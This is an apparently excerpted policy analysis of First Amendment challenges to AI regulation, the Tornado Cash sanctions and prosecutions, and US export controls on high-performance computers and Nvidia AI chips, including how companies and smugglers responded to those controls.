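The comparison with a CD is imperfect because a CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, whereas a language model can give answers its developer never thought of and would disagree with. Paradis admits that a model is far more abstract than a recording but finds nothing in existing case law that makes this difference decisive. His argument is strongest against a law that requires developers to include or exclude particular opinions. It is less convincing against a ban on releasing models that can help people make biological weapons, because that ban would apply equally to the Fox News model and the MSNBC one.

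Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which three legal scholars wrote in 2024, defends that sort of rule. It discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against misuse. The governor later vetoed it. The scholars expected the bill to pass intermediate scrutiny. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they thought a court should strike down rules under which officials rejected every certificate unread or set a standard they knew no developer could meet.

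Another dispute is whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. An American who wants to download a Chinese model may therefore have a better First Amendment claim than the Chinese company that made it. Salib, one of the three scholars who defended the California bill, thinks AI outputs are not communications from a protected speaker. He would give them the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

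Developers' lawyers could learn from Defense Distributed's mistake by describing how researchers examine weights to find out how a model represents ideas, and by pointing to the scientific paper released with the weights. That may well be enough for First Amendment coverage even in the Third Circuit, and the result would then depend on how carefully lawmakers had written the rule. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

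### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court developed such protections in cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it held that a film censorship board must decide quickly and must go to court and prove its case if it wants to stop a film. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), it threw out a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit because the city had no definite standards for refusing one.

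An agency that licenses AI models might have to publish its tests in advance, decide within 60 days and promptly defend any refusal before a judge. The old licensing system for encryption did not reliably provide any of these safeguards. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no firm deadline and that courts could not properly review a refusal.

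Review deadlines are riskier for model weights than for films. If the agency had to approve every model it had not finished testing by the deadline, it might find a problem only after the weights had spread. But letting it refuse whenever it was unsure would make the deadline useless as a protection. A short extension that a judge has to approve might be a reasonable compromise.

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, also concludes that First Amendment protection for a model's algorithms or outputs would not rule out regulation. Mark adds that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in a model, because the Constitution requires fair procedures before the state takes that interest away. Mark's supervisors describe the analysis as a starting point, since the subject was outside their expertise.

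### The most and least exposed parts of an AI rule

A ban on publishing AI research papers would be the easiest part of an AI rule to challenge, because a paper is ordinary speech and requiring official permission to publish it would be a classic prior restraint. The government briefly won such a case in March 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. That September, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The government would find it even harder to show a judge that a paper on, say, a more efficient way to train models threatens the same kind of immediate disaster.

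Engineers write the source code for training programs in languages that other engineers read, and often publish it with a paper to show exactly what they did. Such code would probably count as speech even under the Third Circuit's test. A challenge to a restriction could still fail, as *Corley* shows, but the government would need evidence that the program itself does something harmful. That would be difficult to show for general-purpose training code, because most people use it for harmless work.

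A ban on releasing model weights would be less open to a free-speech challenge than a ban on releasing source code, but it could still be challenged. The government's legal risk would grow if a rule mentioned the opinions in a model's output or treated two equally capable models differently because of their output about politics.

Duties on services and hardware are the least exposed to free-speech challenges. A requirement that a cloud company check its customers' identities, or that a developer protect its weights from thieves, regulates business conduct and does not depend on anyone's message. Requiring an export licence for chips, which are physical goods, does not stop anyone from publishing an idea. Reporting duties need more care. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial kinds of content, because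 it compelled them to speak. Rules on physical goods can also be struck down if they single out speakers, as happened in 1983 when the Supreme Court rejected Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

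## Sanctions and prosecutions over the Tornado Cash mixer

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that people use to hide where their cryptocurrency came from. American sanctions had previously targeted countries, companies and people. The new sanctions also covered software that nobody, not even its developers, could alter or switch off. Use of Tornado Cash still fell by more than 70 per cent. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction the unalterable programs, but by then prosecutors had charged all three founders. Courts in the Netherlands and New York have convicted two of them.

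### How the mixer works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of payments that thousands of computers maintain together, and its currency is ether. Anyone can look up an address, which works like an account number, and see every payment into and out of it. An employer who pays wages in ether can see how employees spend them.

A mixer hides the link between the address money comes from and the address where it ends up. Some mixers are businesses, such as Blender.io, whose customers sent it bitcoin and trusted the operator to pay them back later at a new address. Tornado Cash replaces the operator with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run whenever someone sends them a transaction.

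Each contract manages a pool of deposits of one size, such as 1 ether. The user's computer picks a secret number and sends the contract a scrambled version with the deposit. To withdraw, the user later supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract then pays 1 ether to any address the user chooses. As Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal if 1,000 people have money in the pool. If only one person does, the outsider can tell who made the withdrawal.

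A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's processing fee, and sending it some from an old address would reveal the link between the two. Many users therefore pay "relayers" to submit withdrawals for them. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) gives an example in which the relayer keeps 0.02 ether and passes on 0.98.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019, and in 2020 they gave up the ability to change the pool contracts. About 7,500 computers keep copies of Ethereum's records, so removing the contracts would have meant changing Ethereum itself. But governments could put pressure on the website most people used to reach Tornado Cash, because it needed a host and a domain name, and on the relayers, because they were running a paid service.

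### The sanctions and the companies that obeyed

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. OFAC alleged that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion. The analytics firm Elliptic pointed out that this was roughly the total ever put through it, including legitimate funds. Prosecutors later cited more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. Much of that came from the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who stole over $600 million from the blockchain project Ronin in early 2022.

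Companies reacted quickly. GitHub took down the project's code, and the main website went offline. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze all the USDC in the pools. Exchanges blocked the listed addresses, and some financial websites turned away anyone who had received money from the mixer. Somebody mocked these blocks by sending small sums through Tornado Cash to celebrities, who had no way to refuse them.

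OFAC later explained that it had sanctioned only the copies of the code that the Tornado Cash organisation had put on the blockchain, not the open-source code itself. GitHub restored the project. In the meantime, Matthew Green, the cryptographer who had challenged the DMCA, had posted his own copy on GitHub for teaching and research, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation representing him. The code was therefore never hard to find, but most users had lost the convenient way of running it.

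### How far use fell

Deposits and withdrawals are public, so researchers could count them. Wahrstätter and colleagues used the contracts' logs and found 16,347 deposits and withdrawals in July 2022 but only 1,630 that October, a fall of 90 per cent. Brownworth and colleagues found a smaller fall of 72 per cent in average weekly transactions. They compared the period from January 2020 to the sanctions with the period from the sanctions to December 2023, so their baseline includes early months when the mixer had few users. Cristodaro and colleagues found that transactions on Ethereum and two other blockchains each fell by more than 90 per cent within a month.

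Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because the pools provide the privacy. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits recovered during 2023 to around or above their old levels in every pool except the largest, which takes 100 ether at a time. Brownworth's account looks more reliable, because Cristodaro's own totals for deposits and withdrawals leave about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions, which is a much smaller loss than two-thirds.

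People who kept using Tornado Cash could therefore still hide fairly well, at least in the smaller pools. These counts don't separate criminals from honest users, who probably had more to fear from breaking sanctions than thieves did. But large-scale laundering through the mixer probably became harder, because someone laundering millions would want the 100-ether pool, where activity fell most.

Mixers are unusually vulnerable to this kind of pressure because each user's privacy depends on the other users. When some leave, the rest have less privacy, which gives them a reason to leave too. DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, didn't depend on other users in this way, and neither does an AI model running on someone's own computer.

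Some users may have gone elsewhere. Cristodaro and colleagues could not observe money that moved privately or through other services, and they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. OFAC had sanctioned Blender.io three months before Tornado Cash, and Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions with Blender.io after it was sanctioned. A business with an operator can close completely, but US prosecutors later alleged that the people who ran Blender.io opened a replacement, Sinbad, within months.

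### Block producers that left out its transactions

Ethereum adds transactions to its records in blocks, one about every 12 seconds. Since September 2022, specialist firms called builders have put together most blocks, and other firms, called relays (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers), have passed them on. The network randomly picks a proposer, who chooses a block to add. Builders, relays and proposers can all avoid blocks that contain Tornado Cash transactions.

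Wahrstätter and colleagues examined 443,831 blocks from mid-September to mid-November 2022, using data published by the relays. They concluded that producers who were excluding Tornado Cash made at least 46 per cent of the blocks. Most of the evidence came from one relay, run by the company Flashbots, which had delivered nearly 204,000 blocks without a single Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal. These transactions were rare, but their absence from that many blocks shows a policy of excluding them.

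*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure because it counts only blocks from outside builders and relies on relay operators' own claims. Relays whose operators claimed to follow the sanctions at first supplied over 80 per cent of these blocks, but all of them let some forbidden transactions through. For instance, Flashbots took two days to update its filter after OFAC listed new addresses in November 2022.

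Even widespread exclusion delays a transaction only briefly. If a share *c* of blocks exclude a transaction, and the rest have room for it, it will wait for 1/(1 − *c*) blocks on average. With *c* at 46 per cent, that is 1.9 blocks, or about 22 seconds. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured an average wait of 29.3 seconds in November 2022, up from 15.8 in August, although Ethereum had changed how it made blocks between those months and ordinary transactions had slowed too. To keep a transaction out permanently, validators (the computers that check new blocks) would have to reject any block containing it. Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that the network could not withstand this if more than half of validators took part. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had tried.

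Many more builders excluded Tornado Cash transactions after a Texas judge upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues identified builders from their payments to proposers, and found that by the end of that month the builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash. The mixer now depended heavily on one company, Titan, which built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks and handled nearly all the mixer's remaining transactions. The expected wait for a transaction was still under two minutes.

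The timing suggests that some builders had been waiting to find out whether the sanctions were lawful. Proposers were more consistent. The two largest, which together added about 40 per cent of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary of the New York Fed study. They did so even though blocks with those transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees. The researchers conclude that these proposers object to censorship on principle.

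Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, studied all the Ethereum addresses OFAC had sanctioned, including those of criminals. They found that partial enforcement could not keep forbidden transactions off the network. In the five days after OFAC listed an address, its average number of transactions more than doubled, perhaps because the owners rushed to move their money. Over 50 days, the average did not change significantly.

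### *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*

In September 2022 six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. The users argued mainly that the Treasury had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

The main law behind the sanctions, passed in 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Texas judge thought this covered Tornado Cash because he treated its founders, developers and holders of its voting token, TORN, as an organisation, and its smart contracts as a standing offer to the public in which that organisation had an interest.

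The Fifth Circuit disagreed on 26 November 2024. Judge Don Willett wrote that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody can keep anyone from using the unchangeable pool contracts, and North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The Treasury pointed out that its regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a program running by itself has no one acting as the other party. He also considered the programs to be tools that people use to provide a service, not services themselves. He wrote that Congress would have to fill any gap in the 1977 law.

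The decision was fairly narrow, although the law firm Mayer Brown called it a landmark. It covered only smart contracts that nobody could change, and it did not depend on the idea that code is speech. The Treasury could still sanction a person, a company or a program that somebody controlled.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list but left Semenov on it. Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear recovery in use by that June. The sanctions had failed to survive legal challenge after a little over two years, and by then most users had left.

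### Storm, Pertsev and Samourai Wallet

Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. According to Mayer Brown, both sides agreed that he had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York presented Tornado Cash as a business. Prosecutors said the founders built the mixer's main features, paid for essential infrastructure, advertised it and made more than $12 million in profit. They said Storm kept it running even after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the Ronin theft and he knew the stolen money was passing through. They also said he chose not to adopt strong safeguards.

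Storm's lawyers said he had built a neutral privacy tool, which they compared to encrypted messaging and a hammer. They argued that inventors do not become accomplices by knowing that some people will misuse their tools. They also said that most of the money was not criminal and that the developers had tried to block users in certain countries.

On 6 August 2025, after nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The offence can also apply to a business that moves money it knows to be criminal, even if it is licensed, and prosecutors relied on that version at trial. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

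Storm asked the judge to acquit him. She had heard the arguments but not ruled by late August 2026, when she set a retrial on the two deadlocked charges for 26 April 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). He could get up to 40 years in prison if convicted on both. His lawyers have also pointed her to a recent Supreme Court ruling that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy.

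A Dutch court tried Pertsev first, convicting him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to 64 months in prison. The judges held the founders responsible for what Tornado Cash did and rejected the argument that it ran by itself, since the founders had chosen to build it that way. Pertsev appealed, and the court released him with an electronic tag in February 2025 so he could prepare his appeal. Semenov, whom American prosecutors have also charged, has not stood trial.

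Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app with a mixing service. Users kept control of their coins, but the company's server coordinated the mixing and the company charged fees. Prosecutors said criminals had laundered more than $237 million through it. Both men pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that handled criminal proceeds. That November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Because they pleaded guilty, no court tested the promising defence that Samourai was not a money-transmitting business because it never held customers' money. According to their lawyers, officials at the Treasury's financial-crime agency had told prosecutors that this was probably the case.

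The law is more settled for older-style mixers, which hold users' funds. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating one of these, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court considered whether he could be tried in Washington and whether the forensic evidence tied him to the service.

### Publishing a program and running a service

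*Van Loon* depended on whether anybody owned the pool contracts, while Storm's trial depended on what he had done and what he knew. The same design could therefore defeat the sanctions without preventing his conviction. Prosecutors could point to the infrastructure he had paid for, the advertising and the profits, and did not have to show that he could switch the contracts off.

A person who only publishes code is much safer in the United States. OFAC said it had not sanctioned the code, and Green's copy led to no charges. Two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without criminal intent is not a crime. The department had told prosecutors in April 2025 to stop using criminal cases to regulate cryptocurrency, according to Mayer Brown. But it still tried Storm and then asked for another trial.

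Storm was somewhere between a publisher and an operator, and the verdict does not show which of his actions persuaded the jury. He complains of a double standard. According to court documents cited by The Block, Chainalysis, a company that helped investigators trace the money, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. Relayers were more clearly running a service than someone who only wrote the software. But under the Dutch court's reasoning, even a developer who did nothing more after releasing an unstoppable program might be responsible for how criminals used it.

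The convictions may well discourage others from starting mixers for profit, but they could not close the pools, which the founders no longer controlled. In November 2026, a hacker who had stolen about $270 million began moving tens of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash (Barrington, 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

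## Performance limits on exported computers and AI chips

The Tornado Cash sanctions targeted particular programs, but other rules cover any product that reaches a performance threshold. The United States limited exports of powerful computers this way in the 1990s and has done the same with AI chips since October 2022. Companies mainly asked officials to raise the computer limits, whereas they responded to the chip limits by designing new chips that fell just below them. The new designs were lawful, though they count as evasion in the broad sense used here.

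### Computer limits in the 1990s

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's design instead of timing it on real work. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above the limit because the machines that forecast weather can also simulate nuclear explosions.

From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. It let companies sell freely to Western Europe and Japan and effectively banned sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The argument was mostly about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, traces the limits. From 1995 the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier. Military buyers there had a lower limit until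 2000.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a licence under the 1995 limit. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. When the limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited continuing technological advances in the computer industry as the reason.

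The last increase raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS before the computers it was meant for were widely available. In August 2001 a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit. The White House then told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each server rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. Congress's audit office, GAO, contacted the ten companies the White House had listed and found that only Unisys was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Defense Department officials told GAO that they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what a foreign military might do with the machines. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could do 98 per cent of the department's own military computing. The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough.

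Companies also warned that they would lose customers to foreign competitors, but there was little evidence for this. In 1998 GAO concluded that countries in the third tier could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers told GAO they had lost no sales there to foreign competition. In 2001 Japan, the other leading exporter, sold China, Russia and India no computers in the range that the new limit would free from control. Lobbying therefore probably raised the limit sooner than market conditions required, even if they would have required it eventually.

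Most of the trade was legal. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries, 1,924 of them to China. GAO found that only 141 needed a licence. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) mentions 17 computers that sellers had sent illegally. Russia obtained 16 IBM machines for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, and China returned it in 1997.

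American officials were supposed to visit exported computers to check how buyers were using them. China allowed no visits until 1998 and then decided when they could take place. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some on machines no longer powerful enough to need a licence.

### Clusters and the change of measure

A buyer who could not get one large computer could link many small ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The report called the control system ineffective, which was a little strong, because clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not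 comparable to a single high-performance machine.

Experts had criticised the measure itself for years. In 1995, a Stanford study commissioned by the government called MTOPS a poor basis for export control. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a Defense Department advisory board recommended dropping it. The Center, a research institute, thought no other number would work better and wanted to end the computer controls altogether.

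The delay occurred partly because Congress had written the measure into a 1997 law, which required notices and inspections for computers above a set number of MTOPS. President Clinton said in January 2001 that the controls no longer had a meaningful standard, but kept them because of that law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted short, simple operations that cheap processors performed for sound and video. Counting them could make a computer look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. The new formula counted only calculations on long, precise numbers. It multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction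 to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors.

The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. An ordinary computer reached it at 2.5 trillion actual operations per second (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), and a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion. The formula was better at identifying the specialised machines that mattered most to the military, but it also exempted nearly all other computers from licensing. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for sensitive countries since 2002, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that all but one would no longer need a licence. Officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they had considered.

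### The A800 and H800

In October 2022 the United States set new limits for chips that China could use to train AI. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only if a chip reached both of two limits:

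- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's slower speed on longer numbers. The speed of the links between chips mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

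A chip needed an export licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a processing score of 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16) and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would normally have refused a licence to export it to China. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second, so it was legal to sell without a licence. Nvidia later reduced the link speed of its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which was also legal to sell.

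The slower link was a handicap, but engineers could work around some of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed its software to reduce the time chips spent waiting for each other. Chinese companies could buy H800s for about a year before the US government restricted their export.

### The 2023 formula and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link speed from the test. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the A800, which scored 4,992, needed one.

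The bureau also added a measure called "performance density", the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to counter the use of many small chips in place of one restricted chip. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

If a company cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800. All three would still need a licence, because they would have the same density as the A100, which is about 6.04 with an area of about 826 square millimetres. Four equal chips would each score 1,248 and avoid this test, but the customer would have to buy and connect four times as many chips.

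A lower tier covers weaker chips that have either a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers must notify the bureau 25 days before shipping these chips to China, and the bureau can then require a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit beneath these limits too. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9.

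| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training models, but its memory is faster, and memory speed often matters more when a finished model answers users. The 2023 formula did not measure memory speed. As AI companies spent more of their computing power on running models, the H20 became more useful to them than its score suggested.

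The new rule also had to avoid restricting ordinary computers, a problem with the old MTOPS limits. It exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, scored above 4,800, so the company made a slightly slower version for China.

Companies complained that the 2022 rule had come too suddenly and was too complex for many exporters to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Its concern was reasonable, but acting quickly also had a drawback. Nvidia needed only weeks to design around the rule's formula, which the bureau corrected in 2023 by dropping the link-speed test.

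### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government referred to the chip's memory and link speeds but did not change the published formula. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use. The government reversed its position in July and agreed in August to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

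That December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences for chips with processing scores below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. The administration made this increase because it had decided that selling China a somewhat older chip was worth the risk, whereas the increases in the 1990s were made because ordinary computers had caught up.

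China then discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200, to push them towards Chinese chips (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). The American limit is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies use. Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers may keep Nvidia's sales low even when Washington allows them.

### Smuggled chips

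Selling an A800 to China in 2022 was legal, while shipping an A100 there under false papers was a crime. The two are easy to confuse because both put American chips in Chinese data centres, but only smuggling is evidence that people disobeyed the rule.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports of individual deals, which may miss most of the trade or count some of it twice. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. At a rough price of $30,000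 each, that would be about 33,000 chips.

Four American criminal cases show how the trade works:

- In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping chips through Singapore and Malaysia to hide that they were going to China.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over 400 A100s that had reached China. Investigators had stopped two later shipments of more advanced chips.
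- In December 2025 they announced the case against the $160 million network that Gomes describes. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers through a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors alleged that this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the men used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

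The first three cases involve a few thousand chips in total, a small fraction of the middle estimate for a single year. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, one well-connected supplier moved more chips than those three cases combined. This complicates Wu's expectation that evasion would come mainly from people with little to lose. A senior executive has a lot to lose, but the profits were large and the chips went first to a country where the sale looked legal.

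### Remote use and location checks

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres outside China, for example in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The export rules cover the shipment of the chip, and renting time on it afterwards is usually legal, so a company can train a model on chips that it could not import.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to export-controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It would be easier to enforce than a limit on shipments, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. But the provider would have to know who the customer really is, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a middleman.

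Location checks are meant to counter smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them for restricted chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between computers. Chinese regulators reacted to the idea in July 2025 by summoning Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a hidden tracking or shut-off feature. Nvidia denied that it did.

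### Whether the chip limits worked

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that after three years of tightening export restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, and Chinese models were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of all traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026. They think the controls may have hastened this by forcing China to build cheaper technology.

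Those figures measure popularity, which depends on price as well as ability. British and American government evaluators measured ability more directly when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, Woodward and Rogoyski report. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. On the browser test with 41 flaws, it never gained full control of the software, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The evaluators had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same gap. The tests cover only hacking, but they suggest that "near the frontier" overstates the model's ability in at least one important skill.

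The case that the limits worked rests mainly on the number of chips China has. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison of the two sites suggests that Chinese developers would find it hard to match the largest American training runs at a single site. It does not measure the gap between the two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites.

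Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological* takes a position between the two. It argues that export controls, especially those on chipmaking equipment, can still cause costs and delays, but that they can no longer decide which country leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but acknowledges that downloads are not the same as products or revenue.

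The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the 2022 rule was meant to limit both China's access to advanced chips and its development of AI. It seems to have limited access more than development. Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American rivals, but they have used it efficiently, and they can copy published methods without importing anything.

Strong Chinese models are also weaker evidence against the limits than they seem, because some were built using chips that the limits failed to cover. DeepSeek's H800s, for example, were legal when Nvidia sold them. A tighter formula in 2022 might have slowed DeepSeek down, or it might have led the company to turn sooner to smuggled chips, rented chips or Huawei's chips.

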